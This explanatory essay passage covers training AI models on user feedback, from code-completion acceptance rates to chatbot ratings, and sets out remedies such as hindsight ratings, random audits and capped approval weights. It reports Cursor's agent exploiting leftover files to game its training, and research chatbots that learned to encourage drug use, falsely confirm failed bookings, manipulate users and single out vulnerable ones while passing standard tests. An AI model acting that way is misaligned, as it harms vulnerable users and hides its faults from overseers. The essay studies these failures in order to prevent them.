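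That conclusion depends on the condition at the start, which neither of Composer's tricks met. Even unforgiving users can't correct a model if their complaints don't affect the reward. When a tool call was broken, users could see that the task had failed, but the failure didn't affect the reward. Users could also see when the agent was asking questions instead of writing code, yet the team found that problem by monitoring the rate of edits.

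Simulated training is also less vulnerable to gaming than the argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company removed a feature from a working program and rewarded the agent for rebuilding it. In one case, the agent found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a piece of third-party software. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, much as it had caught the needless questions.

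But those two cases are also the best support for Cursor's view. The agent's shortcuts spoiled an exercise meant to teach it to program, but somebody who had really lost that code might be delighted to recover it from a cache file. Nobody actually made the request in a simulated task, so a model can complete the task without serving its purpose. Completing a real request comes much closer to serving its purpose, because the user wants the result itself.

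As with careless acceptance, much depends on how quickly a mistake becomes visible. Cursor's argument is therefore plausible for whether code works, weaker for hidden security flaws, and weakest for personal advice, where a bad answer may get a thumbs up because it convinced the user. The GPT-4o update does little to support the argument, because although the public objected within days, they did so through complaints, and the users in OpenAI's test had approved of the update.

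Cursor is more cautious in practice than in its argument. Before releasing each new version of Composer, the company tests it on benchmarks that include CursorBench, which it built from its engineers' real coding sessions. Cursor could skip this step if users' responses were enough to expose a bad model.

As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This feedback should be harder to game with changes that only look good. It will also be harder to learn from, since one rejection might follow hundreds of actions, most of them fine.

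Cursor has a partial answer to this problem. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake during training, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changed what the model was likely to do next, and Cursor then trained the model to behave that way without the hint. This targets the exact step that needs improvement. But the developer chooses the hints, so the more it relies on this method, the more the training reflects its own idea of good work instead of the user's.

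## Can a model learn to change the user instead of the suggestion?

Composer raised its reward by exploiting Cursor's rules, and Meta's chatbot did so mostly by adopting a tone users liked. A model could also raise its reward by changing users so that they accept more of what it offers.

Suppose a coding assistant keeps suggesting a popular library, and users reject it 60% of the time because it is slow. The assistant could raise the acceptance rate in three ways:

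- Improve the suggestion, by switching to a faster library.
- Hide the fault, by leaving the speed tests out of its explanation.
- Change the user, by persuading them that speed doesn't matter.

In the choice formula from earlier, a faster library raises U(suggestion), while hiding the tests raises only the user's estimate of it. Persuasion can change U itself by changing what the user values. If each approach raised the acceptance rate from 40% to 60%, the log would look the same in all three cases, and the algorithm would reinforce all three equally. The model can therefore learn to influence users without planning to, if some of its outputs happen to influence them and earn more acceptances as a result.

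### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval would teach a model to manipulate them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. They then built four settings in which harmful behaviour could win approval:

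| Setting | How harm could win approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users liked encouragement to continue a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice | Users who tried something harmful enjoyed it and gave higher ratings | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
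| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained on both with KTO, the method for learning from single labels. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

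Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

When a booking failed, the chatbot often told the user it had gone through. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked for more details. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, and a user who no longer wants to travel has less reason to complain about a missing ticket.

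### Targeting the vulnerable

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction presumably wouldn't approve if it encouraged the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. The group they call "gameable" approved of harmful encouragement, and the other preferred sensible advice. The chatbot received notes about each person, much like a real chatbot's memory, and the notes on gameable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

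Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why this pays. Suppose that a harmful answer wins approval from 90% of gameable users and 10% of the others, while a good answer wins approval from 30% and 70%. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall approval rates are:

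- harmful answers for everyone: 11.6%
- good answers for everyone: 69.2%
- harmful answers for gameable users only: 70.4%

Targeting earns the most approval, but only 1.2 percentage points more than good answers. A developer could easily mistake this difference for a small improvement in quality.

The researchers counted only the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations as positive training examples, which may have made targeting easier to learn. If the 2% of users who were gameable always gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the positive examples (2 ÷ 6.25). A company that weighted every rating equally would dilute these users' influence.

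Removing the word "gullible" from the notes doesn't solve the problem. In a follow-up test, half of the users were gameable, and the only clue was that their notes mentioned red objects while other users' notes mentioned blue ones. The model still learned to target the gameable users, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the original model may have been especially careful with gullible people.

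In another version, all users began with identical messages, so the model had to infer during the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often didn't detect the change. The models trained in these settings frequently scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. The tests didn't include the kinds of users who triggered the behaviour.

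### Safety training and an AI judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, the safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer while still encouraging harmful habits.

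They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harm
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm
- a version that used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them

The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all. The judge was given evidence that the booking tool had failed, and it was instructed to treat hiding an error from the user as deception. Steering a user away by raising doubts about the weather is harder to recognise as manipulation than a false confirmation.

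In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Users' approval continued to determine which of those counted as good.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as benefiting the user. For example, it reasoned that a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days needed "a small hit" to keep his job. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but it suggests that asking a model to think about the user's welfare isn't a reliable safeguard.

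### How realistic is it?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their experiment are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and harmful habits don't reliably lead to better ratings. But they argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would approve of harmful answers, because the model learned to target such users even when they were only 2% of the total. They expect such a minority because some people want validation, some rate an answer before its harm becomes apparent, and some can't see what the chatbot has done. They add that a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

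This is a good reply to the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a product. The simulated gameable users all followed similar instructions, so they rewarded the same behaviour consistently. Real vulnerable people would disagree with one another, and many would object to the harmful answer. Companies also combine users' approval with other rewards, as Meta did with its separate safety reward.

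On the other hand, the model was small and the training method was simple. The researchers found the same kind of problem in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, with less careful tuning. A better algorithm might find manipulative strategies more quickly. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation when feedback rewards it, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback rewards manipulation.

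Studies from 2025 and 2026 have filled in part of that gap. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude and Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to some answers that could harm them. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations that users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Training could have contributed, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or in how much people trust AI. The GPT-4o update shows that a real product can become more flattering.

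In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) repeated the basic idea with new tasks. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model simulated 20 people choosing between two messages, and training reinforced the message most of them preferred. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

Problems such as false claims became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. For example, one training method raised the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%, but lowered the other model's share from 7.8% to 5.5%. Training a model to win over an audience therefore doesn't always make it less honest.

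The results also leave some doubt about why misleading claims increased. In one case, training improved a model's sales pitches by less than 0.1 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, but misleading claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Because the gain was so small, the additional misleading claims may have been a side effect of the training rather than a strategy that won customers.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on a simulated audience can thus produce text that real people find more persuasive.

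### Can suggestions change people's views?

The simulated experiments show that a model can learn to influence its users, but real people might be harder to influence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,506 people, who each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue either for or against social media.

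People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue that social media was good. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any AI text, and the effect was smaller but still present among those who took four to six minutes. Accepting suggestions to finish quickly therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

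The assistants also seemed to affect what people believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their views, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control.

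The experiment didn't record people's opinions before they wrote, so the researchers had to compare groups instead of tracking individuals. A follow-up study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues fixed this in two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views changed less, so the effect didn't come only from learning new arguments.

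The other experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, didn't reduce the effect.

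Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so independent replications would still be useful. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show whether the changes last.

People can adopt a machine's mistakes as well as its opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases where the AI disagreed, and working with a biased AI made their own judgements more biased. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar effect in a simulated medical task, where people repeated a biased system's errors even after they stopped receiving its recommendations.

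None of these experiments trained an AI on people's acceptances, so they don't show that such training leads an AI to influence people. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant's opinion matched their own. If an assistant can move someone's opinion towards its own, it may get more acceptances later. Whether training encourages this depends partly on how far into the future the reward counts acceptances.

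### Rewarding one response or many

Suppose an assistant makes ten suggestions to the same user. If it is honest, the user accepts each suggestion with a probability of 50%, so it earns 5 acceptances on average. It could instead use the first suggestion to make the user more compliant. The user accepts that suggestion with a probability of only 30%, but accepts each later one with a probability of 80%. The total is then

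0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5.

Honesty earns more than influence if only the first response is rewarded (0.5 against 0.3), but influence earns more if all ten are (7.5 against 5). In this example, influence is already ahead after two rounds (1.1 against 1). If the user became compliant only after six rounds at a 30% acceptance rate, however, the two strategies would tie at 5 over the ten rounds.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for a simplified user who can permanently change from one state to another. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the AI can earn without it, training over a long enough period will always favour changing the user.

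Rewarding only immediate responses gives a code completion model little reason to use today's suggestion to make the user more compliant tomorrow. But a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence, because the reward leaves out later harm. Suppose a user normally accepts 50% of suggestions. A misleading suggestion has a 70% chance of acceptance, but the user then loses trust and accepts only 30% of the next nine. The misleading suggestion earns more reward than a normal one if the reward covers one round (0.7 against 0.5), but less if it covers ten (3.4 against 5). Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks now but makes people trust YouTube's recommendations less.

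A short horizon also can't prevent manipulation that works immediately. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave only one reply, and it still learned to encourage harmful habits. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but this became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They expect the danger to grow as methods for training on longer conversations improve.

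OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore discourage some kinds of harmful influence and encourage others.

### Which version of the user counts?

Rewarding only changes that are good for the user may not solve the problem. If the AI changes what the user wants, the user may disagree with their earlier self about whether the change was good.

Carroll and colleagues describe this with a reward function that depends on a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, Bob hates conspiracy theories and values seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions at each moment will make him a conspiracy theorist. Bob is happy with this afterwards, even though he would have wanted to avoid it beforehand.

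Good teaching can produce the same pattern. A programmer may accept 30% of suggestions to write tests, then learn how useful tests are and accept 80%, the same numbers as in the manipulation example. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable even when the mathematics stays the same. The developer therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate, and can't do that from the acceptance data.

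Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Can reward making the user easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores objections they had before the AI influenced them |
| Their preferences at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind |
| The preferences they would have developed without the AI | Doesn't count improvements the AI could help them make |
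| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Their immediate preferences, with no planning ahead | Misses later costs and makes the AI less capable |
| One set of preferences that someone selects as correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every possible version of their preferences | Often allows only inaction |

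Serving the preferences a user had at the start can harm the user, although it may look like the safest choice because the AI seems to gain nothing by changing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he became.

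The last option in the table allows the AI to act only if every version of the user would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. This avoids imposing one version's wishes on another, but one possible version's objection can rule out a change that all the others would welcome. The rule also treats doing nothing as the standard every alternative has to meet, which is itself a value judgment.

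This doesn't make every case difficult. A chatbot's lie doesn't change a traveller's wish to know whether they have a ticket, so the false booking confirmations were wrong by any reasonable standard. Carroll and colleagues also observe that people often help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences should count. A friend can encourage someone to take up exercise they don't yet enjoy without deceiving them.

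Developers can therefore look at how an AI influences people as well as what those people end up wanting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether it changes people's beliefs and decisions. A test like this could identify a chatbot that lies or exploits someone's fears, even if the person is satisfied afterwards. It would be harder to apply to the writing assistants, because they can shift someone's opinion with suggestions that are each true and reasonable but all support the same side.

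## How can the signal be made more trustworthy?

Users accept a suggestion before they have most of the evidence about whether it was any good. A developer can base the reward on what happens later, collect responses in a less biased way, have experts check a sample of them, or limit how much training depends on users' approval.

### Rewarding code that lasts

A programmer may press Tab to read a suggestion more easily and delete it a moment later. If the coding assistant's developer counts only the text that stays in the file, that suggestion is no longer recorded as a success, and a useful function counts for more than a one-word fragment. After years of focusing on the acceptance rate, GitHub reported in October 2025 that a new completion model had increased the number of accepted characters that stayed in users' code by 20%, and the acceptance rate by 12%. If both figures are averages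 per suggestion shown, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07), so the higher acceptance rate didn't come from shorter fragments. The model was also faster, which may explain some of the gain. An early version wrote too many comments, which GitHub had to penalize separately because a pointless comment can stay in a file as long as working code does.

Persistence is harder to interpret for agents, whose edits are larger. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, programmers or agents had changed or deleted about 28% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. But only 36% of the updates that changed agents' code were bug fixes. Others added features or reorganised the code, so a line's disappearance often doesn't mean it was a mistake.

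Whether code lasts also depends on which file it is in. A simple model given only a file's size and recent history outperformed models given the code at predicting whether somebody would change the file. A reward based only on how long code lasts would therefore favour an agent for working in files that nobody changes. The developer can reduce this problem by comparing each edit with other edits to the same project over the same period.

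Waiting for the outcome has a price too. Half of the lines that somebody eventually changed had lasted 40 days or more. Cursor can release a new version of its agent every five hours, so after 40 days the feedback could describe a version about 190 releases old. A developer who waits only an hour gets fresh data but misses most of these changes. (The lines in the study had already passed review, so edits that a user has just received probably disappear sooner.)

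The developer must also decide what to count. Rahman and colleagues imagine a project with 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The short-lived code makes up 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers tested how much such choices matter. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people changed code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did. Results for more closely supervised agents varied less.

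Finally, bad code can last because nobody looks at it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used automated checks to track 464,900 problems that AI tools had introduced into public projects, and 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21%) and more than nine months old (23%), so waiting longer may not expose the rest. Most of the problems were minor, and about 14% of those in a hand-checked sample were false alarms. But one AI-written web request from December 2024 still had no time limit, so it could leave the program waiting forever, and a reward for persistence would count it as a success.

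Rahman and colleagues looked for signs that agents' code survives only because its defects surface later. They found little, since bug fixes made up 36% of the updates to agents' code and a similar 33% of the updates to human code. That is reassuring about how agents' code compares with human code, but it doesn't show that the surviving code is sound. Survival is better evidence of soundness when somebody has since run or tested the code.

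### Rating advice after the outcome

A user who rates advice straight away is partly rating what they expect to happen, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing the judge an outcome before asking for a rating.

The main test was a simulated shop. A customer needs something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer asks questions and then buys one of three products or nothing. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers the score.

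Language models played the customers and judged the conversations. When they judged immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When they judged only after learning whether the purchase met their needs, satisfaction and the true score rose together. Later ratings also did better in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

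Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, which differed in the feedback used to train them:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

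The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second, even though it served people far better.

The outcomes in training were simulated, but the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator should not base the outcome on what the chatbot told the customer. A false promise of 8K resolution can then affect what the customer buys but not the television's actual resolution, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by misleading the customer about the outcome. An inaccurate simulator can still teach the chatbot wrong things.

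The method works best when the outcome reveals the mistake. A buyer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. But in the study with real people, those who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they couldn't have discovered that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. If someone asks whether to confront a friend, the simulator has to predict how the friend will react, and its prediction may contain the same bias as the advice. Asking real users a month later removes the need for a prediction, but few may answer, and a longer delay can reward a model for changing the user in the meantime.

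### Showing some suggestions at random

Neither persistence nor hindsight helps with suggestions that a filter never shows. To learn about these suggestions, the developer has to show a few at random and record how likely each one was to appear.

Suppose an editor could show 1,000 long suggestions. Its filter assigns high confidence to half of them and always shows those. It assigns low confidence to the other half and shows a random tenth of them.

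| | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suggestions | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of display | 100% | 10% |
| Shown | 500 | 50 |
| Accepted | 300 | 10 |
| Weight of each acceptance | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted acceptances | 300 | 100 |

The raw acceptance rate is 310 ÷ 550, or 56%. But each doubtful suggestion that appeared stands for ten that could have, so its acceptance should count ten times. This gives 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%, which is the rate the developer would expect if the editor showed everything. The method is called *inverse-propensity weighting*, because the weight is 1 divided by the propensity, here the chance of display:

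estimated acceptance rate = (1/N) × sum of (1 ÷ chance of display) over the accepted suggestions,

where N is the number of possible suggestions, shown or not. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that the model doesn't learn mainly from cases the old filter already liked.

The correction becomes unreliable when the chance of display is very small. In the example, one extra acceptance among the doubtful suggestions raises the estimate by 1 percentage point. If the editor showed only 1% of them, each acceptance would have a weight of 100, and one extra would raise the estimate by 10 points. Showing more gives a steadier estimate but interrupts people with suggestions they will mostly reject. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden suggestions. It would add some feedback without interrupting anyone, but only from moments when users wanted help,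 so it can't replace a random sample.

Randomly displaying suggestions also doesn't solve the problem of users who don't respond. The developer sets the chance that a suggestion appears and can record it exactly, but can only estimate the chance that a satisfied user responds, as ImplicitRM tries to do.

### Asking why

A rejection would be more useful if it came with a reason. A code editor could occasionally offer three buttons after a rejection, such as "wrong", "not now" and "I'd do it differently". Only "wrong" is a complaint about the code's correctness, while "not now" should affect when the tool makes suggestions. Because the question interrupts users, it makes sense to ask only a small random sample of them.

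Chatbot users often give a reason without being asked. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the user's next message without first turning it into praise or blame. They take an answer the user has already received and calculate how likely the model was to write each token. They then add the user's next message to the prompt and calculate the probabilities again. The training signal for a token is

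log(probability with the user's message ÷ probability without it).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint might lower the probability the model assigns to the words after "yes" from 0.6 to 0.15. The signal for those words is then log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, so training makes them less likely without penalising the "yes", whereas a thumbs down would have penalised the whole answer.

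The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of answer quality. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8 points on the general test but lost about 1 point on difficult prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming. These gains are modest, but the method achieved them without ratings and with conversations from older models rather than the ones being trained.

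The method does not correct what users want. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the hidden reward of the person in the conversation. If that person complains that an honest answer was too harsh, training moves the model towards a softer one.

### Learning from edits

A user who accepts a draft and then edits it provides a version they prefer, which is a better signal than a yes or no. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from these edits. The model can learn to imitate the edited text. It can also learn to prefer the edited text to the original, because the two versions give DPO the pair of answers that an ordinary acceptance lacks. Or reinforcement learning can penalize the model based on how much the user edited.

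Misra and colleagues tested the first two, separately and together, on summaries and emails. Language models played users with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. Some made thorough edits that covered every preference, and others fixed only a few at a time. The table shows how much editing the trained model's drafts still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better:

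| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Try all three models and favour the best | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

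Imitation worked poorly on partially edited summaries because the edited text was still far from what the user wanted. In one case, learning to prefer the edited text made summaries worse than they were without training. Combining the methods was very effective for summaries but did almost nothing for emails with partial edits. The last method was never the best but was the most dependable, because it could drop a model that did badly with the current user.

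Misra and colleagues tested only simulated users, and real people may edit less consistently. If someone sends a draft without reading it, the draft also counts as perfect because it received no edits. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how much a correction matters. Correcting "now" to "not" changes one letter and reverses the meaning, while rewording a greeting may change a whole line.

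Edits can also help without retraining the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) uses a person's past edits to write a description of their preferences and adds it to the model's prompt. This takes less compute than training a model for each user. The user could also read and correct the description, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

### Auditing a random sample

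Edits and complaints come only from users who noticed a problem. To find out what users miss, a developer can give reviewers a random sample of accepted and rejected suggestions, along with enough time and information to judge them properly.

Suppose users accept 800 of an agent's 1,000 suggestions, and the reviewers find that 75% of the accepted ones and a third of the rejected ones are good. Then about 667 suggestions are good, and users accepted 600 of them, or 90%. Users also accepted 200 of the roughly 333 bad ones, or 60%.

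Once the developer knows these two rates, the acceptance rate alone is enough to estimate quality. If s is the share of suggestions that are good, then

0.80 = 0.90s + 0.60(1 − s), so

s = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) = 67%.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The developer can use it to track quality between audits. If the acceptance rate rises to 84% the next month, the estimated share of good suggestions is 80%.

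That estimate is right only if users are as careful as before. Suppose quality hasn't changed, but users have grown more trusting and now accept 72% of bad suggestions. The acceptance rate would again be 84% (0.90 × 0.67 + 0.72 × 0.33), and the apparent improvement would be entirely due to carelessness. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit, especially after training on acceptances, because that training may teach the model to produce bad suggestions that are harder to spot.

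The correction also becomes less reliable as the two rates get closer, because it divides by the difference between them. With rates of 90% and 60%, an error of 2 percentage points in the acceptance rate changes the estimate by about 7 points. With rates of 90% and 85%, the same error changes it by 40 points, and the formula can produce impossible answers such as 107%. If users accept 90% of both good and bad suggestions, the acceptance rate is 90% regardless of quality, and the formula divides by zero.

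A large product can measure its acceptance rate precisely, so most of the uncertainty comes from the audit. If the true acceptance rate for bad suggestions were 55% or 65% instead of 60%, the estimate of 67% would become 71% or 60%. Measuring that rate to within 5 points takes roughly 370 bad suggestions. If a third of suggestions are bad, reviewers have to examine about 1,100 to find that many. Different kinds of suggestion need separate audits, since users may catch most broken code but few security flaws.

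An AI judge could extend the audit if the developer first checks it against people. In their second study, Rahman and colleagues examined why programmers had changed agents' code. Labels from three language models matched human labels about as closely as two people's labels matched each other, while simple keyword rules did much worse. The keyword rules also produced a difference between Devin's code and human code that the human labels didn't confirm. For personal advice, though, reviewers may disagree about what a good answer is, and a judge trained to match them can't resolve that disagreement.

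### Limiting what approval can buy

Even a cleaned-up signal can do harm if training pushes on it too hard. The simplest protection is to give it a small weight beside separate rewards for accuracy and safety, as Meta did with its hearts. Suppose the total score is

(1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval,

where w is the weight on approval:

| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.1 |
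|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Lowering the weight on approval from 0.3 to 0.1 makes the frank answer win. But even at 0.1, the flattering answer would win if its accuracy were above 0.75, so approval can still make up for a small loss of accuracy. Approval's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If they vary ten times as much between answers as accuracy scores do, a weight of 0.1 gives approval slightly more influence than accuracy.

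A stricter method is to set a minimum standard for accuracy. The developer could give a score of 0 to any answer with an accuracy below 0.78, however much users like it, and let approval decide only among the rest. Han and colleagues' similar but untested proposal would count hearts only for helpful answers. The standard depends on how well accuracy is measured, and a model may learn to score well on the measure without being accurate. Accuracy should therefore be measured independently of users' approval, such as by running the code or checking facts against documents.

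Tests before release are a separate safeguard because they can catch a fault whatever its cause. Before its GPT-4o update, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process. A useful test for sycophancy needs a limit set in advance, so that the company can't overrule it because user numbers are good. It also needs simulated vulnerable users, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only with vulnerable users.

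A developer can go further and avoid using approval as a reward. Engineers can instead read a sample of disliked answers, work out what went wrong and write tests for those faults. Bias in users' responses matters much less here because an engineer checks each complaint before acting on it, though engineers still won't hear about faults that users haven't noticed.

GitHub took a similar approach with a version of Copilot that predicts a programmer's next edit. The reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades suggestions against written criteria, which the team updates as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edit. The company uses users' responses later, when it tests promising versions on a small share of real requests. In the November 2025 release, the editor showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 26.5% higher share of them and hid them 25.6% less often. The total number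 of accepted suggestions therefore fell by about 4% (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.96), but programmers were interrupted less often.

This arrangement still selects for acceptance, though far more weakly than training on clicks would. GitHub tested nearly thirty versions over the summer before one did well enough to replace the existing model. The grader's criteria also reflect GitHub's idea of a good edit, so the company needs user tests to find out whether programmers agree.

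### Matching the remedy to the product

For code completion, users respond within seconds and a bad suggestion usually wastes little time, so acceptance can reasonably be a large part of the reward. The tool's developer should weight each acceptance by how much of the accepted text stays in the file, and show a small random share of the suggestions the filter would hide. Security needs its own automated checks and audits.

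An agent's edits are too large to evaluate with one click. Most of the reward should come from tests and security scans, supplemented by persistence, meaning whether users keep an edit, which the developer compares across similar files. When a user undoes an edit, it also helps to ask which part was wrong. Audits should focus on edits that users kept without opening, because persistence is the weakest evidence in those cases.

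Automated tests can't check personal advice, and the person who receives bad advice may be the last to notice, so approval is safer as a way to find faults than as a reward. If a developer does reward approval, it should carry little weight and count only for answers that already meet a standard for honesty. Later feedback is useful when the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether a landlord returned a deposit. When someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, later facts may not settle the question, and the developer needs informed reviewers who can also consider the friend's side.
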